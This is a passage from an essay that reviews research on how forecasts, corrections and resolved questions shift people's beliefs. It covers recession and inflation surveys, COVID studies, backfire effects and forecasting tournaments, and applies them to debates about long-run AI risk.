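The effect shrinks as the question gets further from the forecast, which is mostly appropriate because most workers keep their jobs in a recession. The last row implies that people thought a recession would add about 11 percentage points to their own risk of unemployment, which is not far from the 7-point rise in the rate of job loss during the recession of 2007 to 2009. The effect was also concentrated among people who had been unemployed before or who lived where unemployment was high. People seem to have known roughly how a recession would affect them and to have needed only a forecast of how likely one was.

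A 10-point rise in the chance of a recession also lowered planned growth in everyday spending by 0.13 standard deviations. People's reports of actual spending were too erratic to show whether they then spent less. They did report buying fewer shares. The estimated effect is large, with a 10-point rise making a purchase 5 points less likely, but I would not put much weight on it because it is based on 54 buyers in the optimistic group and 41 in the pessimistic one.

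### Inflation forecasts and forgetting

In a much larger and longer experiment, *Monetary Policy Communications and Their Effects on Household Inflation Expectations*, Coibion, Gorodnichenko and Weber (2022) surveyed nearly 20,000 Americans in 2018. They gave each person one of eight pieces of information, or none, at random, and asked what inflation would be over the next year. They asked again three and six months later. The table shows how far seven of the groups' answers moved compared with those of people who were told nothing.

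| What people were shown | At once | After 3 months | After 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Federal Reserve's inflation forecast (1.9%) | −1.07 points | −0.24 | 0.14 |
| The Federal Reserve's inflation target (2%) | −0.99 | −0.33 | 0.03 |
| Inflation over the past year (2.3%) | −1.03 | −0.03 | 0.20 |
| The Federal Reserve's full statement on interest rates | −1.19 | −0.11 | −0.01 |
| A *USA Today* article about the same decision | −0.44 | −0.12 | 0.09 |
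| The recent rise in petrol prices | 1.48 | −0.18 | −0.15 |
| US population growth (2% in three years) | −0.22 | −0.10 | 0.03 |

Showing people one sentence about the Federal Reserve's forecast lowered their expectations by a percentage point, about as much as showing them the central bank's entire statement. Roughly a quarter of that effect remained after three months, and none remained after six.

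People gave the Federal Reserve's inflation forecast more weight than they gave the recession forecasts. In the group that was told nothing, a person whose first answer was one point higher than someone else's gave a second answer that was 0.66 points higher. (The figure is below one partly because the researchers worded the question differently the second time.) Among people who saw the forecast, the figure was 0.20, so they kept about 30% of their earlier view and took the rest from the forecast. But the figure also fell to 0.43 among people who were told only about population growth, which has almost nothing to do with inflation. Some of the apparent learning may therefore have been people moving their answers toward a number close to 2 that they had just seen.

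The newspaper article had less than half the effect of the official statement, although it was shorter, easier to read and about the same decision. Coibion and colleagues think readers discounted it because of its source. In a separate survey, Americans rated newspapers as less credible on the economy than their friends, the government or social media. The article and the statement also differed in content, so the source may not fully explain the gap. Still, most people who hear about an AI forecast will hear about it from the media, so experiments that show people the forecast directly may overstate its effect.

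These effects could have faded because both groups later saw the same economic data, which should bring their beliefs back together without anyone having made a mistake. But participants in the inflation study also seem to have forgotten what they read. Before the experiment, fewer than one in five knew that the Federal Reserve aims for 2% inflation, and almost 40% thought the target was 10% or more. Three months after the researchers told one group the right answer, that group's average belief was only about a third of a percentage point lower than other people's, and after six months there was no clear difference. New data will not supersede a forecast about 2100 within six months, so if the forecast's effect disappeared that quickly, forgetting would be the more likely reason.

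The changes in behaviour seem to have lasted longer than the changes in belief that prompted them. The participants belonged to a panel that scans its shopping for the market research company Nielsen, so the researchers could see what they bought. People who expected one more percentage point of inflation because of the information were spending about 0.95% more after three months and 0.86% more after six, by which time the groups' expectations had converged. They were also about 1.5 percentage points less likely to have bought a car, a house or another expensive item in the first three months. Similarly, the traders' support for climate policy in *Seeing Green* outlasted the change in their beliefs about the climate.

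How far ahead a forecast looks also seems to matter. In *Forward Guidance and Household Expectations*, Coibion, Georgarakos and colleagues gave more than 25,000 people various combinations of past, current and future interest rates and inflation. Learning about interest rates for this year and next strongly affected people's expectations for the economy, but adding rates for later years had no further effect. Perhaps people saw the later figures as guesswork, or as irrelevant to the coming year. Either reaction would make it harder to change minds with forecasts for the second half of the century.

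### Understanding how fast a virus spreads

In March 2020, the number of known coronavirus cases in the United States rose from a few dozen to about 200,000. Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) thought many Americans opposed restrictions because they imagined the virus spreading at a steady pace, when the number of cases kept doubling. In the second half of March, they ran three online studies with American participants, reported in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*.

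In the first experiment, participants guessed the number of cases on each of the previous five days. They guessed too high for the early days and too low for the latest ones, and so underestimated the growth by 46% on average. Conservatives underestimated the growth more than liberals did, although they guessed higher than liberals for the first three days and did not think there were fewer cases in general.

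The second study gave half the participants a three-sentence warning that many people make this mistake and that cases were doubling every three days. Their guesses followed the true curve more closely than the other half's, and they supported social distancing more. If the warning did nothing, a difference in support that large would arise by chance about one time in fifty. Some effect is therefore likely, but it may have been too small to matter. The warning also made it fairly obvious what the researchers thought, which may have influenced the answers about distancing.

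The third study is more convincing on this point because both groups received the same facts. Everyone read the current number of cases and learned that it was doubling every three days, then estimated the number 15 days later. That is five doublings, so the correct extrapolation is 32 times the starting number. Half the participants first estimated the number after 3, 6, 9 and 12 days, and their final estimates were 2.7 times as high as those of the other half, who estimated only the final number. Those who estimated in steps also supported distancing and a lockdown more strongly, a difference that would again arise by chance about one time in forty. A German study, *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, likewise found that teaching people about exponential growth made them more willing to accept distancing rules.

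So people can read a figure and still not see what it implies. Someone who reads that an AI system's score on a test is doubling every few months may picture a gentle slope, and an experiment could correct that in five minutes. But when virus cases keep doubling, more people are obviously getting sick, whereas two people can extrapolate an AI trend in the same way and completely disagree about whether it ends in disaster, as the two camps in the 2023 study did.

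### When a worse forecast leads to less effort

Lammers and colleagues found that people who expected faster growth wanted more done about it, but Akesson and colleagues (2020) found the reverse in *Fatalism, Beliefs, and Behaviors During the COVID-19 Pandemic*. In an online experiment with 3,610 participants in the US and the UK, they randomly showed some participants a high expert estimate of how many other people each infected person would infect, and others a low one. Most participants had thought the virus much more infectious than experts did, and the estimates partly corrected this. Participants who believed the virus was more infectious were less willing to keep their distance from others.

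The researchers called this a fatalism effect. *Fatalism in the Early Days of the COVID-19 Pandemic* defines fatalism as the belief that one's actions make little or no difference to important outcomes. An invisible virus that people can catch from someone without symptoms makes that belief easy to hold.

The reaction can make sense for someone who considers only their own safety. Suppose a person has ten risky contacts a month and could cut them to five. If each contact carries a 5% chance of infection, cutting down lowers the chance of catching the virus from 40% to 23%, which may be worth the trouble. If each carries a 50% chance, cutting down lowers the chance of catching it from 99.9% to 97%, and the person may decide not to bother.

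This may also explain why the two studies disagree. Lammers and colleagues asked whether people supported measures for everyone, such as a lockdown, which can work even when one person's caution can't. Akesson and colleagues asked what people were willing to do themselves. The difference between the forecasts may also matter. Hearing that cases double every three days suggests that acting this week is much better than acting next week, while hearing that the virus is extremely infectious mainly suggests that it will spread everywhere.

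Messages that accompany a forecast can make people more or less fatalistic. *Negative Affect, Fatalism, and Perceived Institutional Betrayal* describes an American experiment by Hayes and Clerk in which readers became more fatalistic after a message arguing that the pandemic was unstoppable and that fighting it might do more harm than good. A message about standing together and how well people were coping made readers less fatalistic. Fear alone does not have a consistent effect, since more fearful people were more fatalistic in Switzerland but not in Israel.

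For AI, this means that we can predict little about what someone will support from a rise in their estimate of the risk. Someone who goes from 1% to 10% may start to want regulation, while someone who goes from 25% to 90% may conclude that it is pointless. Researchers who ask only for a probability would count both as successful persuasion, and might not notice that the second person had stopped caring about policy. It would be better to also ask how much people think a given policy would lower the risk.

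### Projections that have to be revised

Participants in the recession and inflation experiments saw a forecast once, whereas during the pandemic the public watched forecasts change from week to week and some turn out to be wrong. Kreps and Kriner studied how these changes and errors affect trust in five survey experiments with more than 6,000 Americans. They varied how the uncertainty in COVID-19 projections was described and who criticised the projections.

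Stressing the uncertainty lowered trust in science in some of the experiments. Playing it down raised support in the short term, but the gain could shrink or turn into a loss of trust when scientists later reversed their projections. Criticism from Democratic politicians did more damage than criticism from Republicans, perhaps because people expected Democrats to side with the scientists.

A forecaster who wants attention therefore has a reason to sound sure, and faces the consequences only later. Kreps and Kriner recommend explaining from the start why the numbers are uncertain and likely to change. Some evidence from outside their experiments supports this. *Media Representations of Science during the First Wave of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, which examined news and social media in Ireland, found that changes in scientific advice frustrated people, but that many articles softened the frustration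 by explaining that all scientific knowledge is provisional. People weren't randomly assigned to read those articles, so we can't tell how much they helped.

Projections can also look wrong because people acted on them. Suppose a model projects 200,000 deaths if nothing changes, the government imposes a lockdown, and 20,000 people die. The projection may have been excellent, but anyone who remembers only the first number will think the scientists exaggerated. Many pandemic models described scenarios like this, and *Public views of coronavirus science and scientists* suggests that the public may not always have heard clearly how uncertain they were. Similarly, if a forecaster predicts a serious AI accident by 2028, companies add safeguards in response, and no accident happens, the forecast will look wrong. Forecasters can partly guard against this by publishing two conditional forecasts, one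 with the safeguards and one without.

### Why AI risk is a harder case

In nearly all these experiments, people saw a forecast of the same thing they were asked about, or something close to it. For example, they estimated the chance of a recession, saw a professional's estimate and changed their own. A forecast about an AI proxy has to work in two steps. It must first change what people expect of the proxy, and that change must then affect what they expect by 2100.

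Rosenberg and colleagues' hypothetical worried forecaster and sceptic illustrate how much a published forecast might change views of long-run AI risk. Suppose the forecast persuades each of them to raise the chance of a yes on their own proxy question from 20% to 30%, a change as large as the difference Roth and Wohlfart produced. Given their conditional forecasts, the worried forecaster should then lower their estimate of the long-run risk from 25% to about 22.7%, and the sceptic should raise theirs from 1% to 1.3%. If the effect then faded as it did in the recession study, after two weeks the worried forecaster would be about one percentage point below their original estimate and the sceptic about a tenth of a point above theirs. Even these small changes assume that both keep to their earlier conditional forecasts.

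The second step was fairly reliable in the recession study because people have lived through recessions, but nobody has comparable experience of AI catastrophe. Roth and Wohlfart could compare what workers feared with what happened to workers after 2007.

People could also see fairly soon whether the forecasts were accurate. The figures for the last quarter of 2017 were only months away, inflation data come out every month, and case counts came out every day. Professional forecasters' average forecast for the following quarter had also predicted past recessions well. That gives a reader a reason to move a third of the way towards a stranger's forecast. A forecaster of AI catastrophe can point to good forecasts on other subjects, but readers have to decide how much weight to give them.

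Members of the public might still change their forecasts a lot, because most have no firm view about 2100 and less confident people tend to give new information more weight. The specialists and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had firm views and barely changed them. A learning rate measured among the public therefore can't be applied to the people whose disagreement the proxies are supposed to settle.

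Researchers would also have to choose whose forecast to show. Roth and Wohlfart could truthfully show people either 5% or 35%, because real professionals had given both answers. Researchers asking about AI catastrophe could just as truthfully show 0.1% or 25%. Someone who starts at 3% would lower their estimate after seeing the first and raise it after seeing the second, and they couldn't use any figure due in the next few months to check which forecaster they should have believed.

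## When evidence backfires or is explained away

People sometimes seem to become more confident in a view after seeing evidence against it, which psychologists call a backfire effect. If this were common, settling AI questions in public would be risky, because each answer might strengthen the beliefs it contradicts.

### Two experiments out of five

Much of the worry about backfire comes from a 2010 article by the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler. They gave undergraduates at a Catholic university in the American Midwest mock news stories in which a politician made a dubious claim. A randomly chosen group read versions that included a correction. In the first experiment, the story suggested that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction before the US invasion, and the correction described an official report that found none. Among conservatives, 64% of those who read the correction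 agreed that Iraq had possessed the weapons, compared with 32% of those who didn't.

That comparison involved only 33 conservatives. When Nyhan and Reifler tried a slightly different version of the Iraq story the following spring, the correction made conservatives less likely to believe in the weapons. Their only other backfire in five experiments was on whether President Bush's tax cuts had raised government revenue. Nyhan (2021), in *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, wrote that journalists and researchers had made far too much of this mixed result.

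Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter later ran a much more extensive set of experiments. Mind Hacks' *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018) reported that they thought backfire effects may be neither common nor reliable, and Nyhan said they found no evidence of backfire. Nyhan and Reifler then worked with them to test a correction of a claim Donald Trump had made about crime. The correction made people's beliefs about crime more accurate whichever candidate they supported.

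### How unreliable answers imitate backfire

Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues (2022), in *The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability*, suggest why some experiments find backfire and others don't. In two experiments, with 388 and 532 participants, people rated how strongly they believed 21 false claims, from 0 to 10. One claim was that Marmite, a British spread, is mostly meat. Half the participants read a short correction after rating each claim. Everyone rated the claims again three weeks later.

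In the first experiment, about 13% of people who had read a correction raised their rating of the average claim by two points or more, compared with 24% of people who had read no correction. The 13% alone is therefore not evidence that corrections backfire. Some of the people who read no correction were probably answering almost at random about subjects they had never considered, and others may have found a claim more believable because they had seen it before. The second experiment gave similar figures. Neither experiment found that ratings of any of the 21 claims rose significantly more often with a correction than without one.

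Corrections seemed to backfire most on claims where people who saw no correction gave the least consistent answers from one survey to the next. Differences in consistency accounted for 37% of the variation in backfire between claims in the first experiment and 53% in the second. Corrections were no more likely to backfire on claims that people considered important or had believed strongly, although people would be expected to defend those claims hardest. In an earlier review, Swire-Thompson and colleagues found that 81% of reported backfires came from measuring a belief with a single question, although only half of the measures they reviewed did so.

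A forecaster's probability of an AI catastrophe also comes from a single question, and in the 2023 adversarial collaboration some people's answers changed a lot when they spent longer on it. If researchers asked for estimates before and after a proxy resolved, they would find some people moving the "wrong" way even if nobody had reacted defensively. Researchers can't use the usual remedy, a comparison group that doesn't hear the result, because they can't keep AI forecasters from hearing major AI news. They could instead ask for the same estimate twice in a month without major AI news, to learn how much it changes anyway.

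### Reversal in recent studies

Newer work mostly supports the conclusion that true reversals are rare. In *Assessing How Fact‐Checks Influence Accuracy and Consensus Judgments*, Wack, Allan and colleagues (2026) followed 680 people in the United States, France and South Africa who saw fact-checks of posts about the 2024 Olympics and judged the posts again after the Games. Some of the false claims concerned transgender athletes and security threats, subjects likely to provoke a defensive reaction. The estimated effect on belief was 0.048 standard deviations, which the researchers interpret as no evidence of backfire.

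Wack and colleagues did find that seeing a false claim debunked made people slightly more likely (by 0.125 standard deviations) to think their fellow citizens would believe it. This could matter for AI, because the participants in the 2023 study cared a great deal about whether other people would change their minds. A well-publicised rebuttal of either camp might lead readers to overestimate how many people agree with that camp.

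Porter and Wood (2024), in their review *Factual corrections*, call backfire "exceedingly rare" and suggest that study design may have produced the known cases. Corrections seem to have some effect even on stubborn beliefs. Dolan (2026), in *Data from 28,000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work*, describes a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies) in which fact-checking modestly reduced belief in conspiracy theories. An influential earlier meta-analysis had found that correcting false beliefs about science had no significant effect. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, traced that result to the mistake of averaging two different kinds of effect that should not be combined.

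Hanlon and colleagues cite several studies in which carefully designed climate messages sometimes reduced support for climate action. Wack and colleagues cite research in which fact-checks were more likely to backfire when they came from political opponents. So it may matter who announces the result of a short-term AI forecast or bet. A sceptic may accept a finding from a government laboratory but reject the same finding from a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development.

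Most of these studies also tested corrections of plain factual errors. Telling people that Marmite contains no meat is simpler than telling them that a model has passed a test and leaving them to work out what this means for 2100. Even without backfire, two camps may not come closer. Nyhan reports that facts often move opposing groups in parallel. If news about AI raised a sceptic's estimate of catastrophe from 1% to 3% and a worried person's from 25% to 27%, both would have responded to the evidence but would still be 24 points apart.

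### Accepting the fact and keeping the attitude

People often learn a fact without changing the opinion it was supposed to change. For example, Americans overestimate how many immigrants live in their country. In one study that the political scientist John Sides described for Good Authority, they put the share of the population at 28% when it was 12%. People who overestimate the number also tend to be more hostile to immigration, so correcting them might seem likely to soften their views.

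Hopkins, Sides and Citrin (2019), in *The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration*, used seven experiments over 11 years to test whether giving people accurate information changes their attitudes to immigration. In one experiment, people's estimates of the immigrant share of the population fell by six percentage points after they saw the true figure, and by 11 points if they had first guessed and then learned that they were wrong. Their attitudes to immigration did not consistently change.

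A working version of the paper, Hopkins, Sides and Citrin (2016), gives results for four of these surveys. Participants rated how much immigration they wanted on a five-point scale, and the table compares people who received the true figure with people who only guessed it. A positive number means the information made people want less immigration.

| Survey | Effect of the true figure | Standard error |
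|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| 2008 | −0.29 | 0.14 |
| 2010, first survey | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| 2010, second survey | 0.04 | 0.10 |

The researchers could have reported a backfire from the 2006 survey alone, or successful persuasion from the 2008 survey alone. They wondered whether respondents in 2006 had resented being corrected, since those in 2008 were simply given the figure, but when they tried both methods in the 2010 surveys, they found no consistent pattern. The first experiment on whether an AI result changes minds could easily mislead in the same way.

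Hopkins, Sides and Citrin suspect that the opinion often comes before the estimate. Someone who dislikes immigration may guess a high number of immigrants because it fits that opinion, so correcting the number doesn't remove a reason the opinion was based on. Some people's AI forecasts may likewise reflect their overall view. Someone who distrusts AI companies might predict dangerous capabilities by 2028 without having inferred either from the other, and would be just as distrustful if the capabilities did not appear. Other information may be more persuasive. Good Authority mentions a study in which a broader set of facts, including how well immigrants do economically and learn the language, increased support for immigration.

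People can also accept a fact and change the standard by which they judge it. Rovelo, Hyde and Landgrave (2025), in *Why Does Corrective Information Have a Muted Effect on Immigration Attitudes?*, told some Americans that about 15% of Mexican immigrants received food stamps. People who had guessed too high lowered their estimates, but they did not become more favourable to immigration. Those who had guessed far too high also became stricter about who should qualify. On average, they said that about 43% of Mexican immigrants should be allowed food stamps when they were not given the information, and about 34% when they were.

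Rovelo and colleagues call this shifting the goalposts, but their evidence for it is fairly weak. Among everyone who had guessed too high, the change was under three points and could easily have been due to chance. The clear result came from a subgroup that the researchers had not planned to examine. A simpler explanation is that people who have just read the number 15 may give a lower answer to the next question about percentages, much as some participants in the inflation study moved towards 2% after reading about population growth.

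When an AI model passes a test and sceptics say that the test never measured real understanding, critics often accuse them of moving the goalposts. Sometimes the sceptics are right. Most of the sceptics in the 2023 study said beforehand that advances in AI coding would not change their estimates of the risk, so they would be consistent if they kept those estimates after such an advance in 2030. Observers can tell whether people have moved the goalposts only if those people said in advance what a result would mean to them.

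### Corrections that fade

Even when clear evidence changes someone's mind, the change may not last. In April 2011, Barack Obama released his full birth certificate to answer the false claim that he had been born outside the United States. Nyhan reports that more Americans then accepted that he was born in the country, but that the figure had returned to its earlier level by 2012. The false belief that US troops had found weapons of mass destruction in Iraq also persisted, and 42% of Americans still held it in 2015.

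In the inflation study, forgetting seemed to explain much of the fading. Nyhan adds that politicians and friendly media keep repeating the claims people would like to believe, while most people see a correction once or never. Before the 2016 US election, only 3% of people who read a fact-checked article on an untrustworthy website also read the fact-check. Someone who became more worried about AI after a proxy resolved would go back to the same colleagues and reading, and most of what they heard the next month would support their old view. Repeating the result would probably help, which is one reason to prefer a series of proxies that resolve every few months to a single dramatic one.

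### Blaming a side assumption

A prediction about AI almost always depends on side assumptions as well as a theory of the risk. When the prediction fails, the person who made it can give up one of those assumptions and keep the theory. Bayes' rule sometimes requires this, even though it looks like cheating.

Suppose that a worried person gives catastrophe a 25% chance and expects a serious AI accident by the end of 2028. The side assumption is that a world heading for catastrophe will show early warning signs. If that is right, an accident by 2028 is certain in such a world. If it is wrong, the chance of an accident is only 20%, the same as in a safe world. Then 2028 ends without an accident. How far the person's estimate should fall depends on how sure they had been of the side assumption:

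| Earlier confidence in early warning signs | Chance of catastrophe after a quiet 2028 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 23% |
| 50% | 14% |
| 90% | 3% |

In all three cases, the person should conclude that if catastrophe is coming, the signs will come late. It is therefore reasonable in each case to say "I still think it's dangerous, we just won't get a warning", and we can't tell from that remark whether the person is being honest. The useful check is how far their estimate fell. Someone who was 90% sure of early signs and still says 23% in 2029 has protected the theory from the evidence by forgetting how confident they were.

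Sceptics can also explain away evidence. If they were sure that AI systems would never cause a serious accident, they can blame the first one on a careless operator. Both sides would find this harder if they had written down the assumptions behind each forecast and how likely they thought those were, but most bets record only the event and the stakes.

### What payment changes

People may not actually hold some of the stubborn beliefs they express. When a pollster asks whether unemployment has risen, a supporter of the opposition can say yes just to enjoy criticising the president, because there is no penalty for a wrong answer. Bullock, Gerber and colleagues tested this in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (2015) by paying some Americans small sums for correct answers to factual questions that usually divide the parties. Mother Jones' *Using Cash Rewards to Make Partisans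 Less Partisan* (2013) quotes the results. Payment reduced the gap between the parties' answers by about 55% in one experiment and 60% in the other. When the researchers also paid people for admitting that they didn't know, the gap was about 80% smaller than without payment.

In *You Cannot be Serious*, Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015) offered some people money for accurate answers about the economy and asked others to be accurate. In a summary of an earlier draft that Prior gave to the Washington Monthly, each method cut partisan differences by about half. Since the request worked about as well as cash, the cash may have worked mainly because people inferred from it that the researchers wanted a fact. Prior and colleagues concluded that many partisans otherwise treat such questions as requests for an opinion.

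Nobody in these experiments received new evidence about the economy, so the smaller gaps do not show that anyone was persuaded. Bullock and colleagues think much of the apparent disagreement was never real. Nyhan is less sure, because payment should make answers more accurate if people were hiding what they knew, and studies have had mixed results on whether it does. Paid participants may instead think harder or guess differently. Payment also has only a modest effect on beliefs about the most prominent disputes, and people's financial decisions differ by party in ways that suggest they mean what they say.

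Econlib (2013) objects that real elections resemble the unpaid surveys. One vote almost never decides an election, so a voter loses nothing by indulging a partisan belief. If so, beliefs that disappear when money is at stake can still determine which laws a country passes, including laws on AI.

For AI, the experiments suggest that a bet can show that two people disagree less than their public statements imply. Someone who tells an audience that AI will replace most programmers within two years may decline to bet on it at even odds. But payment can only improve answers that somebody can check. A bettor who carefully forecasts next year's unemployment among programmers might still be careless in a forecast about 2100.

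Paying forecasters for answering "don't know" may be the more useful idea. If they can admit without embarrassment that a probability rests on almost no evidence, they have less to defend when the next proxy question resolves.

### Answers that harm the cause of the person who asked

An AI safety group might propose a proxy question hoping that the answer will make people take the risk seriously. The answer could instead make them take it less seriously, even without any backfire in the psychologists' sense.

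The group might predict an accident that doesn't happen and lose people's trust. Part of that loss would be deserved, because a failed forecast is evidence about the forecaster. But if the group gave the accident a 30% chance, it thought the accident probably wouldn't happen, and the public may remember the warning and forget the number. Outsiders may also lose trust in other researchers who never made the prediction.

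The evidence discussed here for this danger comes from other subjects. The closest case is the pandemic, when scientists who had played down their uncertainty could lose trust after revising their projections. Efforts to counter misinformation are a more distant case. *From emergence to amplification* (2026), a review of responses to false health information, describes research in which fact-checks and media literacy lessons made people more suspicious of all information, true or false. It also describes studies in which warning people who had not encountered misinformation may have done more harm than good. *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations* (2026) found that short videos about manipulation made some viewers worse at recognising honest content, though such effects were typically small. These studies suggest that warnings can backfire, but none of them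 tested how people react to a failed forecast.

A lack of warning signs might also reassure people too much. If no evaluator reports dangerous capabilities by 2030, some people will take this as proof that AI is safe, although the evaluators' tests may have been weak or the question's threshold too high. In the side-assumption example, the absence of early signs in 2028 justified lowering the estimated risk from 25% to 14% for someone who thought a real danger had an even chance of showing such signs. Lowering it to zero would have been justified only if a real danger were certain to show them.

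There is some direct evidence about AI, but it consists of people's predictions about their own reactions. In the 2023 study, a worried participant with the alias Yael expected to lower their estimate only slightly if evaluators found nothing, which is far from treating that result as proof of safety. But Yael had spent weeks on the subject, and a newspaper reader or a legislator looking for a reason not to act might give the same result much more weight. The evidence on how people respond to real results comes by analogy from the second climate market. It is mildly encouraging, because concern rose there even though the early bets were settled in the sceptics' favour.

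Finally, an impressive result may please people instead of worrying them. A safety group might hope that an AI system that runs a profitable company would alarm the public, but many people would want to invest in it. The direct evidence again comes from the 2023 study, in which nearly as many participants expected explosive economic growth to reduce their worry as to increase it. The question was hypothetical, and the participants knew far more about AI than most people do.

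*Seeing Green* offers a contrasting analogy, since even people who received oil and gas shares became more supportive of climate policy. But most Americans had heard for decades that burning oil does harm. Someone who watches an AI system succeed at a difficult job may have no similar reason to think of danger. A safety group that wants to measure danger would do better to ask whether the system also hid its mistakes or ignored instructions, since anyone who isn't already worried will see success alone as good news.

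## What happened to beliefs as AI questions resolved

The specialists and superforecasters who argued for four months in 2022 without persuading each other also made forecasts about the near future. Together, the 89 specialists and 80 superforecasters answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They stopped revising their answers that October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes how the two groups did.

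Both underestimated AI. The table shows the probabilities they gave to the results AI systems later achieved on three tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. AI reached the gold-medal standard there in July 2025.

| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
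| QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Someone who trusted the two groups equally in 2022 could use Bayes' rule to decide which to trust about AI progress now. The specialists gave each of the four results between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the results were independent, together they would favour the specialists by about 65 to one. But they had a common cause, the rapid improvement of language models, so together they are probably only slightly stronger evidence than one of them alone.

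The specialists were less accurate than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the specialists' was $3.50. The specialists also expected machines to remove 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Expecting technology to advance quickly made forecasts more accurate on the AI questions but less accurate on these, and the two groups were about equally accurate across all the resolved questions.

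### Accuracy and beliefs about 2100

In the tournament, the forecasters who were more accurate on near-term questions did not lean towards any one view of long-run risk. The institute divided participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their estimates of various risks by 2100. Every correlation between accuracy and estimated risk was close to zero. Many people hope that near-term questions will reveal whose judgement to trust about the long run, but an onlooker could not have used these forecasters' accuracy to decide how worried to be.

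This may be partly because a person can score well by assuming that the next three years will resemble the last three. Many of the questions concerned rare events, which didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. Individual forecasters could not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. Worried people and sceptics disagree about whether AI will eventually break such trends, and a good score earned by assuming continuity doesn't help settle that.

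However, the absence of a correlation is not strong evidence that accuracy is irrelevant. Only some of the 38 questions were about AI, and with so few questions, luck affects anyone's score. If half of the variation in scores were luck and the true correlation between accuracy and views on risk were 0.2, the measured correlation would be about 0.14, too small to distinguish from chance among 169 people.

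The results weaken one popular argument, that the superforecasters' low estimates of AI risk deserve extra weight because of their forecasting record. That record was mostly in geopolitics, and they did worse than the specialists on these AI questions. The specialists also thought the olympiad result very unlikely, so the results don't vindicate them. Combining everyone's forecasts worked much better than choosing one group over another. Taking the median improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, while the most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations.

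AI forecasters may soon have much longer track records than human forecasters. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) writes that AI systems now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, but that researchers still need to learn how much worse they do on other kinds of question, including conditional forecasts. Even if an AI had an excellent record of predicting elections a month ahead, its forecasts for 2100 would be open to the same doubt as a human's.

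The next large batch of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and specialists gave it 9%. The institute can then check whether people who forecast well over five to eight years have distinctive views about the longer term. That would be a better test than the first, though 2030 is still a long way from 2100.

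### A year of forecasts by people who expected rapid progress

The tournament's participants were mostly surprised by how fast AI improved. A group that already expected rapid progress might have learned something different. At the end of 2024, the AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked its readers to forecast AI progress in 2025, and 421 people did. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Three quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared their forecasts with what happened.

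| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
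| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasts for tests were good, apart from Cybench and to a lesser extent OSWorld. Revenue was a much bigger surprise. Some of the error came from an outdated starting figure in the survey, but revenue also grew almost fivefold in a year, when many participants had expected it to double or triple. Participants could also give a range they were 80% sure contained the answer, but only 58% of the ranges for revenue did.

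Participants also forecast how OpenAI would rate the dangers of its own models. The median participant gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium, and a 65% chance that the autonomy rating would do the same. Both did. The rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks also rose from medium to high, though the median participant gave this only a 30% chance. Many had argued that AI would struggle to invent new threats, and paid less attention to whether it could help people with little training.

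The people most worried about AI still underestimated its commercial success and one of its dangers, but they overestimated how much other people would worry. Some participants had expected job losses and safety concerns to cause a surge of public attention in 2025. About one American in 160 named technology as the country's main problem, a slightly higher share than the year before.

People who expected human-level machines by 2030 tended to forecast faster progress on the tests. They were slightly less accurate than everyone else, but a difference that small would often arise by chance (p = 0.39). Epoch AI points out that people can expect similar test scores and still disagree about when machines will match people at everything, because they disagree about how much the scores mean. A year of good data on those scores therefore gave neither side much reason to change its mind.

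The survey does show how forecasters reacted to one piece of news. While it was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, and the best score on FrontierMath jumped from 2% to about 25%. The median FrontierMath forecast from before the announcement turned out about 30% too low, and the median from afterwards about 10% too high, so the news changed expectations quickly and slightly too much. But these forecasts were about the same test that had produced the news, and Epoch AI's analysis does not report whether anyone changed their estimate of the chance of catastrophe.

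### The same people nine months later

To find out whether beliefs change as AI develops, researchers have to ask the same people again. The LEAP panel does so. In the middle of 2025, it asked how much AI would affect society by 2040, using a ten-level scale that the statistician Nate Silver devised for comparing technologies. Credit cards are at level 7, as a technology of the decade. Electricity is at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. The panel asked again between 20 April and 11 May 2026, in its eighth wave. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the average answers from both surveys:

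| Group | Mid-2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

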